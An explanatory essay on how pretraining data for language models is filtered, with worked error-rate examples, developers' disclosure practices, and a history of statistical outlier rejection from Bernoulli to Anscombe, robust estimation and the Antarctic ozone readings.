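# What pretraining data filtering removes and why it matters for alignment

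## What is pretraining data filtering, and how does a filter decide?

Pretraining data filtering means removing some of the text gathered for a language model before the model trains on it. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in a very large body of text, called its corpus. In post-training, the developer then shapes the pretrained model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. A filter is a rule or a classifier (a program that sorts items into classes) that determines which documents, or parts of documents, to leave out of the corpus.

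Much of the web consists of menus, advertisements, spam and copies of other pages, and training on it wastes computing power. Some web text is abusive or pornographic, and a small part could help someone make a weapon. Filtering has therefore become a concern of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Supporters of filtering argue that a model cannot pass on what it never learned. Critics answer that filters make mistakes, that these mistakes affect some people's writing more than others', and that a model may need to be trained on abusive text to recognise it.

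### From web crawl to training corpus

The largest source of pretraining text is Common Crawl, a public archive of automatically copied web pages. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts its size in late 2023 at around 250 billion pages, or 11 petabytes, with three to five billion more added each month. Developers add source code, scientific papers, books and collections from commercial suppliers.

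Few of them publish figures for what happens next. One exception is Reflection, whose *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) documents the company's first model. Its engineers began with 245 billion raw web pages, extracted the text from each page's code, and deleted exact duplicates, which left 97 billion documents. They then attached measurements and classifier scores to every document and sorted the collection by subject. Within each subject, they removed near-duplicates, then filtered the documents with rules of thumb and finally, except in mathematics, with a quality classifier. The table shows the amount of text through these steps, in trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It leaves out languages other than English, which went through a separate process.

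| Subject | After sorting | After removal of near-duplicates | After rules of thumb | After quality classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.30 | none applied |
| Code | 2.42 | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| Science and engineering | 6.91 | 3.99 | 3.38 | 2.29 |
| Other English | 100.8 | 47.0 | 14.9 | 6.7 |

Less than 7% of the general English text remained at the end. Removing duplicates accounted for more than half of the loss, and the filters discarded about 86% of the text that was left.

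Developers take two further steps to turn the surviving text into a corpus. They remove documents that contain questions from the tests they will use to evaluate the model, since a model that has seen the answers would score too well. Reflection cut the test material into overlapping runs of 13 tokens and deleted any training document that contained at least 30% of a test item's distinct runs. Developers also decide how often the model should see each document. Beam's training used 23.8 trillion tokens, of which 13.7 trillion were distinct, because its engineers repeated the text they valued most.

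### Scores and thresholds

Filters differ greatly in what they measure, but Albalak and colleagues show that they share a form. A utility function $v$ assigns a number to each document $x$, and a selection mechanism turns that number into a decision. In the simplest case the developer sets a threshold $t$ and keeps the document only if

$$v(x) > t.$$

If a high score means something bad, as in a toxicity filter, the filter keeps documents that score below the threshold instead. A rule such as "discard anything of ten tokens or fewer" also fits this form, with a score of 1 for longer documents and 0 for the rest. Developers can avoid a hard cutoff by keeping each document with a probability that depends on its score, or by repeating high-scoring documents and including middling ones once. Some methods delete single lines within a document. Developers run filters in a chain, so a document has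 to pass all of them to stay in the dataset.

The right quality threshold depends partly on the size of the model and the length of its training run. Reflection scored its English web text for quality, divided it into twenty tiers of equal size, and trained test models on different selections. The smallest test models did best on the top three tiers, and the largest did best on the top six. For Beam's much longer final run, the engineers kept the top nine, or 45% of the tokens. A large model needs more text than the best tiers can supply without heavy repetition, so a page in the seventh tier was useful for Beam even though it would have been wasted on a small model.

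### Kinds of filter

The filters that take the least compute are rules of thumb about a document's form, such as its length, the average length of its words, and the share of its characters that are letters. They catch broken pages and keyword lists, but they rely on assumptions about what text looks like. Many developers use a set of rules that originated with MassiveWeb, an earlier web corpus. Reflection tested these rules, at their usual thresholds, on the technical web text it had decided to keep, and found that they would have deleted 80–88% of the tokens in each of mathematics, code and science. That came to about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13% of all the distinct text in the corpus. A page of equations has few ordinary words and many symbols, so a test designed for prose is likely to reject it. Reflection therefore sorted the text by subject first, then searched for separate rules within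 each subject.

A blocklist names web addresses or words that cause a document to be removed or examined more closely. FineWeb, an open web corpus, and the training data for Meta's Llama 3 exclude pages from listed addresses, a step that mainly removes pornography. C4, a widely used corpus drawn from Common Crawl, omits every page that contained even one entry from a public list of obscene words. Such a list ignores context. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) report in *Toxicity of the Commons* that all of the many instances of "bitch" in one set of historical newspapers referred to a female dog or another animal.

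Quality classifiers learn from examples instead of following a hand-written rule. The developer collects documents labelled good or bad, trains a small program to tell them apart, and runs it over the whole crawl. The good examples may come from a reference such as Wikipedia, in which case the score estimates how much a page resembles an encyclopedia article. Reflection instead had a large language model label several hundred thousand documents according to written instructions, and trained a small classifier on the labels. It compared this classifier with those behind two well-known open corpora, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, on a small set of hand-picked difficult pages, some of them well-written texts on taboo subjects. Each classifier was measured by the chance that it scores a good page higher than a bad one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. Reflection's classifier reached 0.91, DCLM's 0.65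 and FineWeb-Edu's 0.52. Reflection's classifier had an advantage because Reflection chose the pages and the labels, and FineWeb-Edu's was built for a different aim, finding educational text. Still, the spread shows that "quality" can mean very different things in different classifiers. Reflection also trained test models on text ranked by its own classifier and by DCLM's. On general web text, the models trained with Reflection's ranking used computing power about 1.35 times as efficiently as those trained with DCLM's.

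Perplexity filters need no labels. They use a small language model trained on reference text, and measure how badly that model predicts the document. For a document of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PP}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the small model gave to each token in view of the tokens before it. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as if it had to pick each time among twenty equally likely words. With a model trained on Wikipedia, edited prose gets a low perplexity and scrambled text a high one, and the developer discards documents above the threshold. So will some good writing that merely differs from Wikipedia. The method also works in reverse: a developer can train the small model on abusive text and discard the documents it predicts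 well. Perplexity measures the wording of a text, though, and a warning against self-harm can share most of its wording with an encouragement to it.

Toxicity classifiers detect rude, hateful, sexual or abusive text. DeepMind filtered the training data for its Gopher model with Google's SafeSearch, which mainly detects pornography. For the open corpus Dolma, researchers trained two simple classifiers, one for hate and one for sexual or otherwise graphic material. These tools work best on text like their training examples. Arnett and colleagues ran a classifier trained on modern web pages over books and newspapers from earlier centuries. It tended to give higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters, and words such as "fear" and "army" also affected its scores.

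Topic filters remove material about a subject, whatever its tone. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose. For ordinary language models, topic filters usually target knowledge relevant to weapons. A developer can save computing power by searching for technical terms first and running a slower classifier only on the documents that contain them.

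### Errors when the target is rare

A false positive is a harmless document that the filter removes, and a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through. Precision is the share of removed documents that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful documents that the filter removed. Moving the threshold usually improves one of these ratios and worsens the other.

A classifier can have high recall and a low false positive rate but still have very poor precision. Suppose a corpus of one million documents contains 1,000 harmful ones, and a classifier catches 95% of the harmful documents and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 950 harmful documents and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 9% of the documents it flags are harmful.

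| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 950/10,940, or about 8.7%. The filter removes more than ten harmless documents for every harmful one because there were 999 times as many harmless documents to begin with. To raise precision to 50% with the same recall, the developer would need to reduce the share of harmless documents removed by mistake from 1% to under 0.1%.

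Rates that low are possible for some targets. Reflection transcribed PDF files with software that occasionally gets stuck repeating a phrase, and built a detector for the spoiled pages. The detector caught 92% of them and wrongly flagged 0.06% of clean pages. In the invented corpus, those rates would mean 920 correct removals and about 600 mistaken ones, a precision of roughly 61%. Reflection measured 89.5% precision on its own pages, where the fault was more common than one in a thousand. But endless repetition has a plain statistical signature, which harmfulness lacks.

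Whether losing 9,990 documents matters depends on which documents they are. If they are spread evenly over the corpus, the filter removes only 1% of the harmless text on any subject, which matters little. But a classifier's mistakes are concentrated in documents that resemble its target. Suppose 20,000 of the harmless documents discuss the dangerous subject for good reasons, and all the false positives are among them. The filter then deletes about half of the legitimate writing on that subject, even though its false positive rate is still 1%.

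### Harmful subjects and harmful intent

Mendu and colleagues (2025) address such mistakes in *Towards Safer Pretraining*. They object to filters that divide text only into safe and toxic, and add a middle class, topical, for text about a harmful subject without harmful intent. An IBM page on ethical hacking and clinical guidelines on eating disorders are topical, while a guide to buying drugs on the dark web and a community that promotes anorexia are toxic. The scheme covers hate and violence, ideological harm (such as disinformation), sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm.

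Mendu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify three million web pages, a million from each of three collections, to measure how many were toxic and how many were topical. It labelled 4.1% of pages toxic and 3.4% topical in raw Common Crawl, 2.1% and 6.8% in C4, and 3.9% and 10.6% in FineWeb. C4 and FineWeb had already been filtered, and Mendu and colleagues attribute part of their higher topical share to quality filters, which discard shopping pages and so leave proportionally more news, health and law. C4's word list seems to have reduced toxic sexual material, which made up 0.5% of C4 and 2.2% of the raw crawl. But toxic pages about hate and violence made up 0.3% of C4 and 0.2% of the crawl. Filtering FineWeb by subject alone would remove nearly three topical pages for every toxic one, even if the filter identified every page's subject correctly.

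People can draw the distinction fairly consistently. Two experts independently labelled 491 pages, and their agreement was 0.77, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Programs do less well. Measured against the experts' labels for toxic pages, GPT-4o with carefully developed instructions had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79. Perspective API, a commonly used toxicity classifier from Google, had a precision of 0.80 but a recall of only 0.51. GPT-4o's recall was lowest for ideological harm and for hate and violence. Much of the difficulty with hate and violence came from pages that report a hateful statement or a violent act without endorsing it, which are common in news.

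Even the 0.87 can't be assumed to hold for a whole crawl. Mendu and colleagues picked the 491 pages to represent every kind of harm, so toxic pages make up as much as a third of the set, compared with about 4% of Common Crawl. They also chose many of the harmless pages because they were near misses. Toxic pages are rarer in a whole crawl, which lowers precision, but so are near misses, which raises it, and the published figures aren't enough to calculate the net effect. Reflection handled the same problem for its repetition detector by weighting each test page to match its true frequency in the corpus.

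Developers also don't always care about the intent behind a document. To keep a model from producing abuse, a filter should distinguish toxic text from text that only discusses a toxic topic. But if the developer wants a model that can't explain how to culture a pathogen, a sober laboratory manual is worse training data than a furious rant, and a topic filter removes the manual on purpose.

### What developers disclose

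By 2026 filtering had become a recognised safety measure. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published that August by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists five current safeguards against misuse such as biological attacks: pretraining data filtering, post-training, monitoring, access control and evaluations before release. Maiwald and colleagues call filtering one of the most common safeguards for open-weight language models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download. Filtering is attractive for these models because users can often remove their other protections with few resources. According to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing their weights.

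It is therefore awkward that they publish so little about it. Reflection, which makes the open-weight model Beam, is unusually open about its quality filters, and even gives the error rate of the program that detects blank pages. But it covers safety filtering in a single paragraph. Reflection says it removed duplicates to limit memorisation, filtered out sexual and similarly unsuitable content, and deleted or masked sensitive personal data, and that "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" will come in future. It gives no threshold or error rate for the safety filters and does not report how much text they removed.

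Anthropic's standard disclosure is even shorter. The system card released with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", and Anthropic uses the same words for Claude Sonnet 5.5. "Classification" could mean a quality classifier, a toxicity classifier, a topic filter for weapons-related biology, or all of them. Outsiders can't tell from this description which of these Anthropic used or what it removed.

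Commercial secrecy probably explains some of this, since a good filter saves a great deal of computing power. Albalak and colleagues complained in 2024 that knowledge of effective data selection was concentrated in a few organisations, many of which do not share their methods. Outside researchers have mostly had to use open corpora such as C4, or build their own filters and train their own models.

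## When did statisticians think an odd observation could be thrown out?

A developer who sets a filter's threshold decides in advance which data to discard. Astronomers and surveyors argued about the same decision from the eighteenth century on, but their data were numbers, and applying their conclusions to text requires a separate argument. They measured one quantity many times, such as the angle between two landmarks. The readings always differed slightly, and occasionally one was far from the others. That reading could be a mistake in writing down the number, or the only sign of something that didn't show up in the other readings.

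Throwing out observations could change the answer a great deal. In 1755 Roger Boscovich, a Jesuit scholar, estimated how far the earth departs from a perfect sphere. He had measurements of the length of a degree of latitude from five places, and each of the ten possible pairs gave a separate estimate. According to Harter's *The Method of Least Squares and Some Alternatives* (1974), the average of all ten estimates was a flattening of 1/255, and dropping the two most discrepant changed it to 1/195. Boscovich published both figures but was not satisfied with either.

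### Bernoulli and Bessel

In a memoir for the St Petersburg Academy's volume of 1777, the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli criticised astronomers for discarding readings they judged too far from the truth and then giving all the rest equal weight, as if a reading's reliability dropped from full to nothing at some cutoff. Bernoulli didn't think a large discrepancy was enough reason to reject an observation, and would do so only if some accident had made it suspect.

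Bernoulli also proposed a replacement for the plain average. He assumed that errors follow a semicircular curve, with small errors the most common and errors beyond a fixed limit impossible, and he took as the true value the one that made the actual readings most probable. Surprisingly, with three readings this estimate lies nearer to the isolated reading than the average does. A curve with a hard limit must cover every reading, so the most distant one has the most influence on where its centre falls. Assuming that large errors are rare but possible would move the estimate away from the isolated reading. Harter notes that the method's weak point is the particular curve Bernoulli assumed.

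The German astronomer Friedrich Bessel was stricter. He wrote in 1838 that he had never rejected an observation merely because of its large residual, the gap between a reading and the value that best fits all of them. He gave every completed observation equal weight. In *Rejection of Outliers*, Anscombe (1960) quotes his reason, which was that only this rule could "remove arbitrariness from our results". An observer who is allowed to drop readings may drop the inconvenient ones. The economist William Stanley Jevons added in 1874 that the divergent number might prove to be the true one, so to neglect it was "to neglect the possible clue to a great discovery".

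One reading can ruin an average if it is wrong enough, however many good ones there are. Anscombe observed that even writers who condemned all rejection tended to make an exception for "obviously incorrect readings". They disagreed about which readings to reject, and about whether a person or a formula should decide.

### Peirce's formula and Airy's objection

The American mathematician Benjamin Peirce published the first rejection rule based on probability in 1852. He shared Bessel's wish to remove arbitrariness, but sought to do it with a calculation. Suppose that $k$ of the readings look doubtful. Peirce would reject them if

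$$P(\text{errors with all readings kept}) < P(\text{errors with } k \text{ dropped}) \times P(\text{exactly } k \text{ abnormal readings}).$$

The last factor penalizes discarding readings. Without it, discarding the most distant ones would nearly always look like an improvement, because the remaining readings agree more closely.

The arithmetic for Peirce's criterion was laborious, so Benjamin Gould published tables for it in 1855. Ross (2003), in *Peirce's criterion for the elimination of suspect experimental data*, sets out a modern version. The user calculates the mean and the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the mean. A table gives the greatest distance from the mean allowed, in standard deviations, for one doubtful reading in a set of that size. If a reading lies beyond that limit, the user moves to the stricter limit for two doubtful readings, and so on until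 no more readings fall outside. The user keeps the original mean and standard deviation throughout.

The United States Coast Survey used Peirce's rule for years, but even its users still disagreed about which observations to reject. Gould reworked one of Peirce's examples and rejected one observation where Peirce had rejected two. A later reviewer trusted neither result, because both men had used a wrong standard deviation.

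George Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, objected to the whole approach in 1856. According to Harter, Airy concluded that probability theory fails for extremely large errors and that the size of a residual can never justify rejection by itself. Airy thought an observer could reject a result only after judging the causes of error and how large an error they could produce. The American astronomer Joseph Winlock replied in Peirce's defence the same year.

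Airy's first point is persuasive, because Peirce's calculation relied on the bell-shaped normal curve even for extreme errors, which are too rare to check it against. The curve describes ordinary errors well, and observers have seen thousands of those. Hermann Laurent made the same complaint in 1875 when he asked which astronomer had ever mismeasured an angle by 361 degrees, an error to which the normal curve gives a positive probability. But Airy's alternative depends on the observer's judgement, which Bessel and Peirce had both wanted to avoid.

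### Chauvenet's rule at work

William Chauvenet, another American astronomer, offered a simpler rule in 1863. Take the suspect reading and work out how many readings in a good set of $n$ should lie at least that far from the mean. If the expected number is below one half, reject it:

$$n \cdot P(|Z| \geq k) < \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where $k$ is the suspect's distance from the mean in standard deviations and $Z$ follows the normal curve. The user then recalculates with the remaining readings and tries again.

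A small data set shows how the rule behaves. The economist and statistician Francis Edgeworth built it for *On Discordant Observations* (1887) so that he would know the right answer. He added up ten random digits at a time, which gives 45 on average, and then spoiled the last of seven sums by writing a 1 in front of it:

45, 23, 31, 50, 42, 45, 136.

The mean is 53.1. Chauvenet's rule takes two passes.

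| | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 7 | 6 |
| Mean | 53.1 | 39.3 |
| Standard deviation | 37.7 | 10.2 |
| Farthest reading | 136 | 23 |
| Its distance in standard deviations | 2.20 | 1.60 |
| Chauvenet's limit | 1.80 | 1.73 |
| Expected number at least that far out | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Decision | reject | keep, and stop |

The rule removes the mistake and keeps 23, a genuine sum, although Edgeworth put the odds against such a deviation at about 100 to 1. Peirce's rule gives the same result. The new mean of 39.3 is still well below 45 because the genuine sums happened to be low. All seven average 38.9 when the last is counted as 36, its value before Edgeworth altered it.

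The rule fails easily, however, because a bad reading inflates the standard deviation used to judge it, here from 10.2 to 37.7. In a set of seven, no reading can lie more than 2.27 standard deviations from the mean, however wrong it is. A second mistake can make the rule miss both. Had Edgeworth also turned the 50 into 150, the standard deviation would have been 52.4, and the 150 would have been only 1.58 standard deviations from the mean. Chauvenet's rule would have kept both mistakes and given a mean of 67.4.

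The rule also discards good data. In a large set of good, normally distributed readings, it rejects at least one about 39% of the time. Edgeworth added that the mean and standard deviation are uncertain in small sets, so the limit should be wider. When he corrected for this in Chauvenet's worked example, the reading Chauvenet had rejected fell inside the limit.

The formulas also give conflicting results. In Ross's example of ten pressure readings from one experiment, eight lie between 98.1 and 103.0 kilopascals, and the other two are 89.0 and 90.0. Peirce's rule rejects both low readings, while Chauvenet's keeps all ten. Ross prefers Peirce's rule because it can handle several suspect readings together. But rejecting the two low readings cuts the standard deviation from 5.02 to 1.66, so the experiment appears three times as precise. That is an improvement if the gauge stuck twice, but the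 new precision is false if the pressure really dropped twice, and neither formula can distinguish the two cases.

### Glaisher, Edgeworth and the cause of the discrepancy

In 1873 the English mathematician James Glaisher argued that rejection rules of this sort contradict themselves, because they assume the ordinary average is sound in order to show that some readings don't belong in it. He was criticizing a rule by the astronomer Edward Stone, who would reject a reading when it was more likely to be a mistake than an ordinary error. Stone's calculation depended on how often an observer blunders, which Glaisher thought nobody could find out. Glaisher preferred to keep every reading and give the doubtful ones less weight. He would calculate an average, reduce the weights of the readings far from it, and repeat. Stone answered that even a rough guess at the frequency of blunders would be good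 enough.

Edgeworth explained that such able people disagreed because they had different causes of error in mind, and each method suits a different cause. He made up a set of numbers for each cause.

In the set that ends in 136, mistakes are larger than any honest error. Ten digits can't add up to 136, so common sense is enough to reject it, as Airy had said. For another set, Edgeworth supposed that a careless clerk sometimes records the sum or difference of two numbers instead of one:

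50, 54, 41, 73, 46, 38, 49.

Here 73 might be a mistake or an honest extreme. Edgeworth put the odds against such a deviation at about 250 to 1, but he had worked through 280 sums, so one was to be expected. A rule like Stone's will sometimes discard a good number in such a case, and Edgeworth thought the loss could be worth accepting to get rid of serious mistakes. His last set contains no mistakes at all:

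31, 45, 43, 100, 43, 47.5, 100.

Each number is ten times the average of a varying number of random digits. The first two 100s each come from a single digit, while one of the 43s comes from a hundred. The plain mean is 58.5. A method that estimates each reading's reliability from the data gave Edgeworth 47.5, much closer to the intended 45. Weighting is right here, but it would do harm in the other sets by giving less weight to valid readings, such as 23, because they are far from the centre.

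Edgeworth also noticed that it is easy to misjudge the most extreme member of a group. Augustus De Morgan had found that the digit 7 is scarcer than expected among the first 608 digits of π, and by his reasoning the odds against this being chance were about 45 to 1. But De Morgan had picked out the most deviant of the ten digits, and when Edgeworth allowed for that, he put the odds at about 5 to 1. The most extreme reading in a set needs the same allowance, because the more readings there are, the farther out it will lie by chance.

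The American M. H. Doolittle had drawn a related distinction in 1884, between blunders in recording and errors that reveal a fault in the other observations. A large discrepancy is more worth rejecting if it is a blunder and more worth keeping if it reveals such a fault, so its size makes the decision more important without showing which choice is right.

### Anscombe's insurance policy

Twentieth-century statisticians mostly treated rejection as a significance test. They chose how often a rule should reject something from a good set, commonly 5% of the time, and derived the limit from that rate. Pearson and Chandra Sekar (1936), in *A Criterion for the Rejection of Outlying Observations*, warned that a rule can meet this condition and still be a poor tool. A rule that discarded a random reading from every twentieth set would meet it. Anscombe noted in 1960 that Peirce and Chauvenet had in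 effect chosen a rate near 50% and their successors 5%, and that "no one seems to have asked" why.

Anscombe first gave three reasons why readings differ, using the example of measuring the heights of people who work at a particular place. People's heights would differ even if every measurement were perfect. This is inherent variability, and nobody can reduce it without changing the population. Measurement error comes from using the instrument, and Anscombe also included arithmetic mistakes in this category. Execution error is any other difference between what the investigator meant to do and what happened, such as measuring a visitor who doesn't work there or choosing a biased sample.

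Anscombe called a reading an outlier if its residual was abnormally large, whatever the cause, and spurious if a large measurement or execution error had spoiled it. He thought an investigator who was sure that an outlier was spurious, and couldn't correct it, would be right to discard it "and all memory of it". If the outlier came from inherent variability, as with one very tall employee, it might still make sense to leave it out of a particular calculation, but the investigator should report it. William Kruskal, writing in the same journal that year, was stricter and wanted investigators to report apparent outliers even when they were confident of the cause.

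Usually the investigator can't tell whether an odd reading is spurious. A chemist who runs the same analysis every day may want a fixed rule for rejecting readings, and Anscombe compared such a rule to fire insurance. A householder considers the premium, the protection, and the danger of fire. For a rejection rule, the premium is the percentage by which the rule increases the variance of the final estimate (its average squared error) when all the data are good. The protection is the reduction in squared error when some of the data are spurious. The danger is how often spurious readings occur, which is hard to learn without a great many readings. Anscombe thought someone who knows fires happen needn't measure the danger exactly, provided the premium is small and the protection good.

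For a large sample with a known standard deviation, the premium for rejecting everything more than $t$ standard deviations from the mean is approximately

$$\int_{|z|>t} z^2\,\phi(z)\,dz = 2t\,\phi(t) + \alpha,$$

where $\phi$ is the normal curve and $\alpha$ is the share of good readings that the rule rejects. Anscombe worked out the cut for two premiums, and the size of error against which each gives good protection.

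| Premium | Cut, in standard deviations | Good readings rejected | Error needed for good protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.14 | 0.17% | 5.1 standard deviations |
| 1% | 3.37 | 0.08% | 5.4 standard deviations |

A spurious reading has only about a 2% chance of not being rejected if its error is the size shown in the last column, and about a 50% chance if its error equals the cutoff.

The premium is much larger than the share of readings rejected, so the rejection rate alone can understate the harm a rule does. A 2% increase in variance does as much harm as losing 2% of the sample at random, yet the rule removes only 0.17% of it. Rejecting one good reading therefore does about as much harm as losing twelve at random. The difference comes from the $z^2$ in the formula. Removing a reading shifts the average in proportion to the reading's distance from the centre, and the squared error grows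 with the square of that shift.

The same formula counts against Chauvenet's rule. His limit for 100 readings is 2.81 standard deviations, which gives a premium of about 5%. For 1,000 readings it is 3.48, which gives a premium of 0.7%. The danger of mistakes does not justify this difference. Anscombe's figures support a rule Thomas Wright proposed in 1884, which rejects anything beyond 3.37 standard deviations whatever the sample size.

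If the investigator must estimate the standard deviation from the same few readings, the rule may be worthless. With three readings and a 2% premium, it rejects the highest or lowest reading only if that reading is more than 82 times as far from the middle one as the other is. An error of 79 standard deviations would have an even chance of being kept. Anscombe called this rule "utterly useless and absurd", and suspected that such rules perform badly with fewer than about 30 readings.

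In a more complicated experiment, a formula may show that there is a mistake but not which reading is wrong. Anscombe described nine yields in a balanced three-by-three design. One was 13.9 and the others were between 4.9 and 6.4, but three readings, including the 13.9, had the same large residual, and rejecting any one of them made the rest fit. Choosing between them required the outside knowledge that a yield can't be negative. Rejecting either of the other two would have implied a negative yield, so 13.9 was probably a miscopied 3.9.

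Anscombe himself noted limits to his calculation. It measures loss by the accuracy of an average, and a different purpose would need a different measure. It assumes that the good readings follow a normal curve, so the premium doesn't include the harm of discarding a true exception. It also assumes that whatever spoils one reading doesn't affect neighbouring readings.

### Keeping the reading but limiting its influence

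Glaisher's preference for weighting returned in a more systematic form as robust estimation, the design of estimates that a few bad readings can't move far. In 1960 the American statistician John Tukey studied contaminated data, in which most readings come from one normal curve and a small share come from another with the same centre but three times the spread. With no contamination, the variance of the median (the middle reading) is 57% larger than the mean's in large samples, a very high premium in Anscombe's sense. With about 10% contamination the two are equally good, and with more the median is better.

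Peter Huber found a compromise in 1964. His estimate $m$ solves

$$\sum_i \psi(x_i - m) = 0, \qquad \psi(r) = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } |r| \leq c \\ c \cdot \mathrm{sign}(r) & \text{if } |r| > c. \end{cases}$$

Readings within a distance $c$ of the centre count as they do in an ordinary mean, and more distant readings count as if they were only $c$ away. With $c$ at 1.5 standard deviations, the estimate's variance is about 4% higher than the ordinary mean's when the errors are normally distributed.

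Edgeworth's numbers allow a comparison because we know the unspoiled value of the last reading, 36. For Huber's method, the table uses 9.1, the true standard deviation of such sums.

| Method | With 136 | With the correct 36 | Shift caused by the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 53.1 | 38.9 | 14.3 |
| Mean after Chauvenet's rule | 39.3 | 38.9 | 0.5 |
| Median | 45 | 42 | 3 |
| Huber's estimate | 42.6 | 39.2 | 3.4 |

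The median equals 45 exactly only by luck. Rejection limits the damage best here because it removes all of the mistake's influence. But if 50 had become 150 as well, Chauvenet's rule would have kept both mistakes and left the mean at 67.4, while the median would have stayed at 45 and Huber's estimate would have been 44.2. Rejection works very well, but only when it identifies the mistake. Robust methods give up some accuracy when mistakes are easy to identify in order to avoid large errors when they are not.

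By 1989 the method was becoming more common in laboratories. That year, *Robust Statistics: How Not to Reject Outliers*, by the Analytical Methods Committee of Britain's Royal Society of Chemistry, presented it to chemists as an alternative to rejection.

Box (1979) objected in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building* that statisticians should put their effort into models that represent reality better, and keep the classical methods of estimation. Outliers were only one way for a model to be wrong, and dependence between successive readings could matter as much. Anscombe pointed out that the median is sometimes the wrong quantity to estimate. If a factory's output varies from day to day, its owner needs the mean output, which includes the exceptional days. Giving those days less weight makes the estimate steadier but moves it away from the mean.

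### The ozone readings over Antarctica

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their Halley station had fallen steeply. NASA had been measuring ozone from the Nimbus 7 satellite since 1978, and a story soon spread that its software had thrown out the low readings as errors. The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim tried to trace the story, but nobody who repeated it could supply facts, so he wrote to NASA. He published the answer in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990).

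Richard McPeters, who headed NASA's ozone processing team, replied that the software never simply discarded data. It flagged ozone readings below 180 Dobson units as possibly wrong. One instrument made 50 million measurements a year, some bad because of encoding or transmission errors, and there were no reliable readings that low before 1983. McPeters traced the myth that the software discarded data to a colleague's mistaken answer in a television interview.

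*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) adds a technical reason. The software compared each signal with 21 standard ozone profiles, which ran from 200 to 650 units, and couldn't reliably process values far outside that range. The paper reports a "large rejection of data over Antarctica" for September and October 1983. The readings stayed on file, but the software didn't accept them as sound measurements until the team extended the profiles to lower ozone values.

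The NASA team saw a sudden increase in flags when it processed the October 1983 data in the middle of 1984. The only ground data it had to check against came from the South Pole, where the station reported about 300 units. That looked normal, because Antarctic stations had found spring levels of about 300 in the 1950s, according to NOAA, the American oceans and atmosphere agency. But the South Pole operators had used the wrong wavelengths, so their figures were unusable. The station's October 1984 data agreed with the satellite's. In December 1984, five months before Farman's paper, the team submitted a conference abstract on the low values, and it presented the results in August 1985.

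Farman was more critical of NASA. He agreed that it had deleted nothing, but in an interview quoted in a reader's comment on a 2017 article at RealClimate, a climate science blog, he said that NASA had flagged about 70% of the October data and that no one was looking at it. McPeters and Bhartia were defending their own team, but the abstract supports their main point, that the team had found the anomaly before Farman published. The RealClimate article blames poor communication more than the software. A member of Farman's group had written to NASA about the low values in October 1983, but the letter went to a centre that didn't handle the satellite data.

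Kleespies (2015), in *Discovering the ozone hole*, recalls an earlier hint from 1978, when he worked for a NASA contractor and mapped where the software had failed on satellite data from 1970 and 1971. Some of the failures were ozone values below a limit that he remembers as 200 units, and these were mostly over the Antarctic. The senior scientists discussed the map for most of an hour and reached no conclusion.

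Anscombe's calculation assumed that spurious readings occur independently, and random transmission errors should be scattered over the globe. The rejected readings were concentrated over one continent. This was a reason to look for a common cause, though it didn't prove the readings were real, because the sun is low there and the instruments are noisier when the sun is low. The scientists could see the pattern only because the software had recorded what it rejected and where.

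## Do the statisticians' arguments apply to text for language models?

Some web text is spurious in Anscombe's sense. When software decodes a page with the wrong character set, it produces strings of symbols that nobody wrote. A model can learn as little about language from these strings as a surveyor can learn about an angle from a miscopied figure. Machine-generated filler, such as a page of keywords meant to attract search engines, is more like an execution error, because the developer meant to collect writing and collected something else.

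By contrast, people write slurs, posts in rare dialects and papers on weapons on purpose, and the crawler copies them correctly. These texts are part of the inherent variability of human writing, so removing them changes the population instead of correcting a mistake. Whether a text belongs in the corpus does depend on what the developer set out to sample. A forum post in dialect doesn't belong in a corpus of edited prose, but it is a valid observation in a corpus of how people write. The employees in Anscombe's example were a definite group before anyone measured their heights, whereas a developer has to decide what the corpus should represent, and choosing the filter may be the only way they decide it.

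### An outlier rule for documents

Some filters are outlier rules in the literal sense, because they calculate a number for each document and discard the documents farthest from the centre. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, describe one that needs only word counts. The prior of a token $x$ is its share of all the tokens in the corpus:

$$p(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\sum_{x'} f(x')},$$

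where $f(x)$ is the number of times the token occurs. Tokens with high priors, such as "the" and "is", mostly do grammatical work, while those that carry the subject matter have lower ones. Well-formed sentences mix the two kinds in fairly steady proportions, so a document with an unusual mixture may not consist of sentences at all. For each document $d$ with tokens $x_i$, the filter calculates

$$\mu_d = \operatorname{mean}_i\,[\ln p(x_i)], \qquad \sigma_d = \operatorname{std}_i\,[p(x_i)].$$

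It then finds the median of each quantity over the whole corpus and discards the documents that lie farthest from either median. Documents with an extreme $\mu_d$ mostly contained line breaks, special characters or foreign-language text. Many of those with an extreme $\sigma_d$ were lists of nouns.

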